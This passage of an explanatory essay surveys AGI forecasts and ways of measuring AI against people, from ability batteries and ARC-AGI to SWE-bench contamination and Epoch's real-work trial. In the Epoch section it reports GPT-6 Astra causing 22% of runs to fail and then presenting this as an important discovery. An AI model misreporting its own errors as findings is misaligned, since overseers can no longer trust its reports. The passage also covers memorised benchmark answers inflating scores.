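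The passage of time explains only part of this change. Three to five years from June 2026 runs from mid-2029 to mid-2031, while two to three years from October runs from late 2028 to late 2029. Hassabis therefore brought forward the early end of his range by about eight months and the late end by about twenty. However, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that news outlets disagree about what he said earlier in the year.

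By AGI, Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Passing would be impressive evidence, but hardly any physicist could do it, so a system could fail and still match most people at everything they do. Hassabis gave no probability with his range, so it will be hard to say how wrong he was if AGI comes in 2031.

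Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, gives probabilities for his lower bar, minimal AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports his earlier estimate. In November 2026 he raised it to a provisional 65% before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

The two founders are forecasting different things, though both seem to expect them around 2028. Legg also describes a "full AGI" that covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, which sounds much closer to what Hassabis has in mind. In the earlier interview, Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, at least a year later than Hassabis's range for what seems to be a similar target.

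### Who answers, and how they have done

A survey's results depend on who agrees to take part. In 2016, 21% of the researchers contacted responded. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 were among the most cited authors in AI. AGI researchers were the group most eager to respond, and they may have been inclined to expect AGI early. In the 2023 survey, people who had gone to college in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else did.

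Company leaders see unreleased models, so they may know things that outsiders don't, but they also have products to sell and money to raise, which could bias their forecasts. Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at a product launch. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasts come from institutions independent of the companies.

AI company leaders' recent forecasts have been more accurate than their incentives would suggest. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and so did Todd. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Advances they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

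AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a much worse record. Of five prominent predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the one that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Anthropic head Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. These results are compatible with Todd's, because the Ledger counts a prediction as wrong even if it comes true a few months late. It also picks the boldest claims, and five is a very small sample.

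Some of the experts' forecasts were far behind actual progress. In the 2023 survey, researchers thought AI would take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. They expected robots to be able to wire a new house ten years sooner than that. OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, came about three years after the survey. In spring 2026, the LEAP experts predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

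Success at such short-term forecasts doesn't show who is right about AGI, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025 progress about as accurately as people who expected it later. Both groups can foresee next year's test scores and still disagree about how much further AI has to go. No one has a record of correct AGI forecasts, because none of those forecasts has been settled.

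Better definitions would remove part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR (2025) investigated the source of such differences in a pilot study with only eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. The experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8%. When asked to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts barely moved, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters rose to 18%, so most of the disagreement was about whether AI would gain that ability.

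The experts and superforecasters remained far apart on the effects of faster progress. The experts put the chance of each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, at more than 18%. The superforecasters put each below 0.5%, and the gap didn't close when both groups supposed that progress had become three times as fast. The experts generally took this speed to mean that AGI existed, while the superforecasters were split on that. Although METR had defined the speed-up carefully, people still imagined different kinds of AI.

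## Test batteries that compare AI with people across many abilities

People who answer surveys about when human-level AI will arrive imagine different machines. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving real systems a test battery, a set of tests that together cover many mental abilities. Psychologists have used batteries on people for over a century, and two groups have recently adapted the idea to AI. One group reduces the results to a single percentage, while the other reports how a system compares with people on each of ten abilities.

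### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The 33 researchers who wrote it include both Gary Marcus, the skeptic who made the bet with Brundage, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. The definition leaves out physical skills and compares AI with one educated person, not with the combined skills of many specialists.

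To turn the definition into tests, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists developed the theory by giving many people many different tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together. For example, people who are good at repeating a list of digits tend to be good at repeating a list of words, which suggests that both tests draw on the same ability. The result is a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory, at least implicitly.

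Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten domains from it and give each one 10 points, so that breadth counts. A system that gets all 100 is AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture (1) |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
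| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Finding the rule behind examples (2), adapting to unstated rules (1) |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Images and video (3), sounds (2), combining senses (1) |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything (10) |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Made-up facts (4), fluency (2) |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | Perception (2), visual reasoning (2), generating images (1), scanning (1) |
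| Hearing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, voice, rhythm and music (1 each) |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Seven of the ten speed tests (7) |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **43** |

The three memory domains account for 22 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lost. In one storage test, the user shows the system a movie and asks about the plot a week later. In another, the system has to keep following a formatting rule from earlier in the week. Neither model retained such information between conversations, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. The retrieval domain includes a check for invented facts, on which both models scored zero. One question, for example, asks about Napoleon's campaign in South Africa, where he never fought.

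The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models. A straight line through these two results would reach 100% in early 2029, but it would be a poor forecast. All the gains came in seven domains, three of which are now at or near their maximum scores. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve at all, and the total cannot reach 100% unless they do.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the battery's tasks and give examples, but don't supply a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Anyone can try the tasks on a system and mark the results. Testers can switch to better tests as they appear, but two testers could reach different totals. Anyone using the battery for a forecast would have to name the testers in advance, or people could dispute whether the predicted event had happened.

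The standard is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. A score of 100% requires mastery in every domain, which Hendrycks and colleagues say is different from having a college degree. Many graduates would presumably lose points on rhythm or mental rotation.

No official score exists for the models of late 2026. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The reasoning gap has probably narrowed since GPT-5, because the battery counts puzzles like those in ARC-AGI as on-the-spot reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3. It is harder to guess how much the other gaps have narrowed. The 57% figure is for a 2025 model, so it is more than a year out of date as a measure of the current distance to AGI.

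### What an average hides

Adding up the points lets a system make up for a complete failure in one domain by doing well in others. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this is a mistake, because mental abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for instance, and learning needs long-term memory. Fourati therefore replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages called the generalized mean. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is

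*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is *n* divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

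Suppose a system scores 80 in eight domains and 10 in the other two. The arithmetic mean is (8 × 80 + 2 × 10)/10 = 66. The geometric mean is the tenth root of 80⁸ × 10², or about 53. The harmonic mean is 10/(8/80 + 2/10), or about 33. A system with 66 in every domain would score 66 on all three.

| Scores in ten domains | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
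| Eight at 80, two at 10 | 66 | 53 | 33 |
| Eight at 80, two at 20 | 68 | 61 | 50 |

The last row shows that raising the two weak domains from 10 to 20 adds 2 points to the arithmetic mean but 17 to the harmonic mean.

Fourati's measure is the average of *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure, far below their ordinary averages of 27% and 58%. (Fourati's total for GPT-5 is one point higher than the published 57%.) Fourati also tried the method on 17 ordinary benchmarks and four newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Models with similar averages got very different scores because some were much more uneven than others.

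The objection is sound, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede it. They warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total. But Fourati's overall figure of 24% depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, and a single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero too. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of the full score, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. No test of memory is precise enough to tell a millionth from a hundredth, yet using a hundredth would raise the geometric mean to about 39% and the overall figure to about 36%.

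Fourati cites other benchmarks as support. Versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because ARC-AGI-2 measures something different. For example, it doesn't test whether a model can remember what it learned the day before.

The geometric and harmonic means can also be too strict. Either would give a deaf adult who scored zero for hearing an overall score of zero, even with full marks in the other nine domains. Fourati's replacement for zeros would raise the geometric mean only to about 25%. The problem gets worse when Fourati applies the geometric mean inside each domain. GPT-5's hearing score then falls from 60% to nearly zero because it failed at rhythm, music and speech sounds, even though it got full marks for recognizing speech. No formula that treats all ten domains alike can reflect that some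 gaps matter far more than others. For example, forgetting everything overnight would prevent a worker from managing a project, but being unable to keep a beat usually wouldn't.

A system scores 100% under any of these averages only if it gets full marks in every domain. Fourati and Hendrycks would therefore agree about when AGI has arrived, though they disagree about how close a system is before then.

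### DeepMind's profile of ten faculties

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published at Google DeepMind in March 2026 has no total. It has ten faculties, eight of which are basic:

- perception
- generation, meaning the production of text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches.

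The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic faculties at once. Speed isn't on the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure it separately.

The first step is to test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out, meaning developers have not seen them and can't train on them. They should range from easy to very hard for people. They should also come in different formats, because a system may do well on multiple-choice questions and badly when it has to write its own answers. An independent organization should check both the tasks and the results.

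Next, a large group of people takes the same tests, with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school (high school in the US). This is a more ordinary group than the skilled adults in DeepMind's earlier "Levels of AGI". Burnell and colleagues say earlier proposals, such as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with people, which this step would provide.

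Finally, the testers work out what percentage of the people the system beats in each faculty. A system might be at the 95th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for learning. The percentiles for all ten faculties form its profile, and each should come with a margin of error, partly because an AI system can give very different answers when it repeats the same task. The paper illustrates the method with three hypothetical systems and doesn't include a profile of a real one.

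### How few people are above average at everything

Burnell and colleagues single out systems that score above the human median in all ten faculties, and expect them to do well in many real situations. Very few people meet that standard, although half of all people are above the median in any given faculty.

If the ten abilities were independent, the share of people who passed would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. But people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. If every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores jointly followed a normal distribution, exactly 1 person in 11 would pass.

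A simple model shows why. Each person has ten talents and one handicap, all drawn independently from the same bell curve, and each ability is one talent minus the handicap. Any two abilities share the handicap, which supplies half of the variation in each, so their correlation is 0.5. A person is above the median in an ability when that talent is larger than the handicap, so they are above the median in all ten when the handicap is the smallest of the eleven numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1/11, or about 9%.

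Under the same assumptions, only about 60% of people would be above the 10th percentile in all ten abilities. About 1 in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile in all ten, which is the highest profile Burnell and colleagues describe.

A machine that passes the all-ten test is therefore much more well-rounded than a typical person, so its forecast arrival date should be later than that of AI about as capable as an ordinary adult. Burnell and colleagues write that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. If "lags behind" means scoring below the median, about ten people in eleven would also fail to meet this standard.

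A person who misses the median, for example by scoring at the 40th percentile, is usually still in the normal human range, but a machine can be far below it, as GPT-5 is with its score of zero for memory storage. A profile shows how large each gap is, which a pass or fail result does not. For many purposes, a minimum lower than the median in every faculty, such as the 10th percentile, would be closer to what people mean by human-level.

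### A competition to fill the gaps

Burnell and colleagues found good existing tests for some areas, such as problem solving and world knowledge, but few for others. So in March 2026 they launched a public competition with the data science website Kaggle, which offered $200,000 in prizes and gave entrants one month to create new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

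*Turn Bench*, which won a prize for executive functions, consists of simple games. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a blog post by one of its two designers, explains how they work. In the farm games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, so a good player may have to abandon the original plan. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, spent five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this was a critical mistake, then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

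In the other set of games, the player sends creatures into battle and has to discover which are strong against which. The model Qwen3-30B found a good matchup on its third turn but spent about ten more turns confirming that the alternatives were worse. By then the strengths were about to reverse. The designer's human testers found the games trivial.

These games isolate a recognizable failure, sticking to a plan after it has stopped making sense. But they had only five human testers, far short of the large representative sample that Burnell and colleagues call for. Five people are enough to show that a game is easy for some humans, but not whether a model is at the 5th percentile or the 30th.

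*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entrant's planning test, in which the model draws up a work schedule and a program can check whether a better one exists. The Turn Bench designer also considered measuring metacognition with bets. Suppose a model wins $1 for a correct answer, loses $4 for a wrong one, and can decline to answer. To maximize its average winnings, it should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. Testers can then compare its choices with how often it is right, without relying on its stated confidence.

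Less is known about the four top prizes of $25,000. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech, reports that one went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognize their own uncertainty. It also reports complaints on the forum Hacker News that another winning entry was obviously AI-generated. Even if the complaints are right, a test written by AI could still be good. Data from a large human sample and evidence that the scores predict something outside the test would establish its quality.

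### Whether human tests work on machines

Intelligence tests are useful for people because the results generalize. A person who can solve calculus problems can usually also remember yesterday's meeting, so an employer can infer a lot from a short test. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is built on such correlations, all of them observed in people. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage, a combination that is extremely rare in humans, so inferring its memory from its mathematics score would have been badly wrong. Testing more abilities leaves less to infer, but testers still need evidence that each test measures the intended ability in a machine.

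Human tests also tend to leave out questions that almost everyone can answer, because such questions don't help to tell people apart. For machines, these may be the most informative questions. In November 2026 DeepMind launched a benchmark of this kind, which Kelly (2026) introduced in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. Its 544 prompts test how reliably models answer simple, everyday questions. Rojas (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the aim is to check whether models are right every time, not just once. A model that gets a question right 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of getting it right ten times in a row.

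Tools create another difficulty, because a system can use them to get around a weakness. For example, a model without long-term memory can reread all its old notes before each task, and one that invents facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of general ability. Burnell and colleagues judge only what the whole system achieves, not how, so a system that reliably recalls last week's conversation from a file passes their test.

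The second view is more useful for forecasting what AI will be able to do. An employer cares much more about whether the system remembers the client's instructions than about where it stores them. But Hendrycks and colleagues also predict that rereading notes will stop working on tasks that build up days or weeks of information. Testers can check this prediction, but not with a five-minute memory test.

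Poor results can be misleading too. The Turn Bench designer worried that a low score might reflect the prompt rather than the best a model can do, since small changes to the instructions can change its score. Testing each model with many different prompts would help, but the designer had already struggled with the cost of running eight games in 100 scenarios each.

Nobody yet knows how well these scores predict success at real work. Psychologists have decades of evidence linking people's test results to their performance at work, but the Turn Bench designer points out that little such evidence exists for language models. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long projects, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to demonstrate such links. Until then, they recommend testing a system on the work it will do.

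## Why no single test settles the question

People who announce that AI has reached human level usually point to one striking result, such as a conversation that fooled the judges or a perfect exam score, rather than a full set of tests. AI has now passed several tests that people once expected to settle the question, but the question is still open.

### Passing without being general

For decades the best-known criterion was Turing's imitation game. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a controlled version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system for five minutes, then decided which was the person. In some games the researchers told the AI to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

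| System | Judges took it for the human | Judges were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 playing the character | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 playing the character | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.5 without the character | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without the character | 21% | 79% |

Turing had predicted that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time. GPT-4.5 met that standard even without the character, and when it played the character, judges chose it far more often than the real person. But ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns people's statements back into questions, missed the standard by only seven points and did slightly better than GPT-4o. Playing the character also doubled GPT-4.5's score without adding to its knowledge or reasoning. A short chat with ordinary judges therefore measures how human a system seems, which is largely a matter of style.

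Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad have to write full proofs, so style doesn't help them. AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced in July 2026 that their AI systems had perfect scores on that year's problems. According to NDTV, only seven of the 666 human contestants (about 1%) did as well, though the contestants are among the best young mathematicians in their countries.

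These systems are much better than nearly everyone at a very hard kind of reasoning. But the olympiad has only six problems, which contestants get nine hours to solve, so it can't show whether a system could run a project for a month or learn a new job.

### Six months from zero to a perfect score

ARC Prize designs its tests to be harder to pass with narrow skills. They use unfamiliar problems that ordinary people can solve and that require almost no prior knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows several pairs of colored grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

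In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% on the test of the same name. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In 18 months, the test had become saturated, meaning it was nearly useless for comparing the best models.

ARC-AGI-3 saturated even faster. It replaces puzzles with turn-based games in which the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. When the test launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026).

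| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | |

These scores depend on both whether the model finishes and how many actions it takes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public played the games first. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A score near 100% therefore means roughly that the model finished every level and rarely needed more actions than the baseline. With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI.

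People can solve all of the games, but a typical person may not score 100%. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. If the average was similar on the games behind the official scores, GPT-6 Astra already scored above the average person in September, even with the standard harness.

The two harnesses differ in what information they keep available to the model. The standard one, which is the same for every company, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations to fit its context window. These changes made more difference than extra reasoning time. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. With the adapted harness, it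 scored at least 96.7% at every setting, and the test cost less to run.

ARC Prize reports both figures because they measure different things. The standard harness compares companies' models under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapted harness shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The second seems the fairer comparison with people, who can remember their reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI also uses both features in its ordinary products, so they aren't specific to this test. The comparison would be less fair if the model could write and run its own programs during the games, as it can in another harness that ARC Prize tried, because the human testers had no such tools.

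The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is therefore only partly right. When OpenAI turned on the same two features for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, still far below the newer model's 99.9%, so the newer model clearly contributed a great deal. But a different harness can raise scores more than those two features did. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached that score with the company's own harness, compared with 30.16% without it. A model that could do much better may therefore score low because the software around it is poor.

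Even the ranking of the best models depends on the choice of harness. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first to reach 100%, but on the standard harness it is behind Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 79% (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

None of this makes either model AGI. ARC Prize said at launch that saturating the test would not be proof of AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's result. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most real problems.

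### Leaked answers and faulty marking

A high score can also be wrong, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming. It consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken.

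OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. By then progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the slowdown came from the models' limits or from flaws in the test. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of 138 problems that o3 did not reliably solve in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

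Most of the faulty problems had tests so narrow that they rejected correct solutions. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned. Other tests were too broad. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also checked the fixes for two other bugs.

If 59.4% of the 138 problems are faulty, about 82 problems are affected, or 16% of the whole test. A perfect programmer who couldn't guess what the hidden tests required might score only about 84%. The best models were already close to that, so a higher score would have been suspicious.

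OpenAI had such grounds, because its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that the setting came from its memory of the project's later release notes. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had improved over the previous six months.

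To find out how common this was, OpenAI used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. All three could reproduce details that must have been in their training data. For example, given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the problem's text and its official fix, with exact line numbers. Researchers call this contamination. It is like seeing an exam in advance, though the developers may not have intended it, because the code and its fixes are public.

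The two faults made each other worse because unfair tests lowered the scores of models that had to work out the answers, while models that remembered them could still pass. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

The AI company Cognition built FrontierCode to avoid these problems. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that maintainers of well-known open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. Cognition doesn't publish the tasks, which makes contamination less likely. The maintainers also set the standard, which is whether they would accept the change into their own project.

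Each task has a list of criteria, some of which are "blockers" that would make a maintainer reject the change. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets, including those for readability and style. In one task, the model had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout the project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The program printed exactly the right text, but the solution failed because a later change to the function could make the first line inconsistent with the rest.

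Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version from October 2026, with larger changes and 43% more blockers. It emphasizes thoroughness, meaning what a good engineer would do without being asked, such as fixing the same bug in a second place when the bug report mentions only the first. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version and 45.5% on this one. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

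A score of 49.1% understates the share of the model's solutions that maintainers would accept, because rejected solutions score zero and accepted ones usually score less than 100%. If accepted solutions averaged 80%, for instance, maintainers would have accepted about 61% of all solutions.

Cognition sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in how the models rank. But its own model, SWE-2, fell from third of eight models on the old version to sixth on the new one, which suggests that the company didn't design the test to favor itself. The tasks are secret, though, so outsiders can't easily check them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* gives the previous version a verdict of "Not enough info".

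FrontierCode also can't show whether AI is above or below the human level without scores from human programmers on the same tasks. Its standard comes from some of the world's best open-source developers, and many professionals might fail to meet it too.

Coding tests also rank models differently. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that SWE-2 beats Claude Fable 5.1 by 73.0% to 67.4% on DeepSWE but loses by 27.3% to 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4. Neither result alone shows which model programs better, let alone which is closer to human level.

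### From tests to real work

Another approach is to test AI on an organization's own work. Epoch AI did this in autumn 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round with six models and 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by hand against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% means Epoch could leave the task to the AI.

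The best models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or returned every piece of work. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgment. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as an important discovery about the models.

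A second round in November included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the staff standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests they couldn't simply check and improve their own work.

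An AI that meets 82% of requirements on average may still complete few tasks in full. If a task had ten requirements and the AI had an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten only about 14% of the time. With a 65% chance for each, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. In practice the failures are unlikely to be independent, but small improvements in the average could still produce a sudden jump in the number of tasks that AI can take over.

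The trial covers only a few tasks at one research organization, and the people who judged the work also do that work for a living. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch partly automated that step and dropped it from the trial. The finding that no model met the standard on any task therefore applies only to the remaining tasks. The standard was also high. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor, though not of an employee, when they analyzed a data center.

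Even so, the trial is good evidence that models with the same overall benchmark score can differ greatly at work. The index's overall score also obscures some differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee split the index by field for the previous pair of models and found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but was behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

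Two broader tests of paid work gave very different results for GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI's GDPval gives AI tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare the results with a professional's work without knowing which is which. They judged GPT-5's work at least as good about 40% of the time. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses 240 freelance projects, and evaluators decide whether a client would accept the result. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7% of the projects, and the best agent on 2.5%.

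GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so these figures no longer show what AI can do, but the contrast between them still matters. GDPval supplies a clear description and the necessary files, while the freelance projects include complete animations, games and architectural designs. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, Florian Brand and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI concluded in February 2026 that tests of economic value use tasks too self-contained to indicate full automation. Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* that Scale AI similarly found in June, using a new benchmark, that agents rarely meet professional standards.

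The newest test of this kind, GDPx, came out in November 2026 with 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, though they consider it bad at software engineering. Epoch's trial put the same model 17 points behind Fable 5.2. Both results can be right because the tests cover different work.

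For GDPx, Kan and colleagues chose the fields where they think the best AI will matter most, and they call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does. Their approach makes sense for tracking the leading models. But share of the economy is what matters for OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns "most economically valuable work", and a model could lead GDPx while still being unable to do most jobs.

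### When moving the goalposts is fair

People who think AI has already reached human level often complain that skeptics keep changing the standard. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a friend of the writer says that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike or even superhuman. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that whenever a machine learns to do something that seemed uniquely human, people decide that the skill was only mechanical.

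Chess is the classic example. People treated it as a sign of real thinking until Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and then it mattered much less. This looks like evasion, but there was a good reason for it. Before the match, someone might have thought that a machine without general intelligence had only a 1% chance of ever beating the world champion, while a generally intelligent one had a 90% chance. If they gave a particular machine a 10% chance of being generally intelligent, a victory should have raised this to

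(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 91%

But Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and it could do nothing else. Its win showed that a machine doesn't need general intelligence to win at chess, and that the 1% was badly wrong. If a narrow machine is just as likely to win as a general one, winning is no evidence of generality and the estimate stays at 10%.

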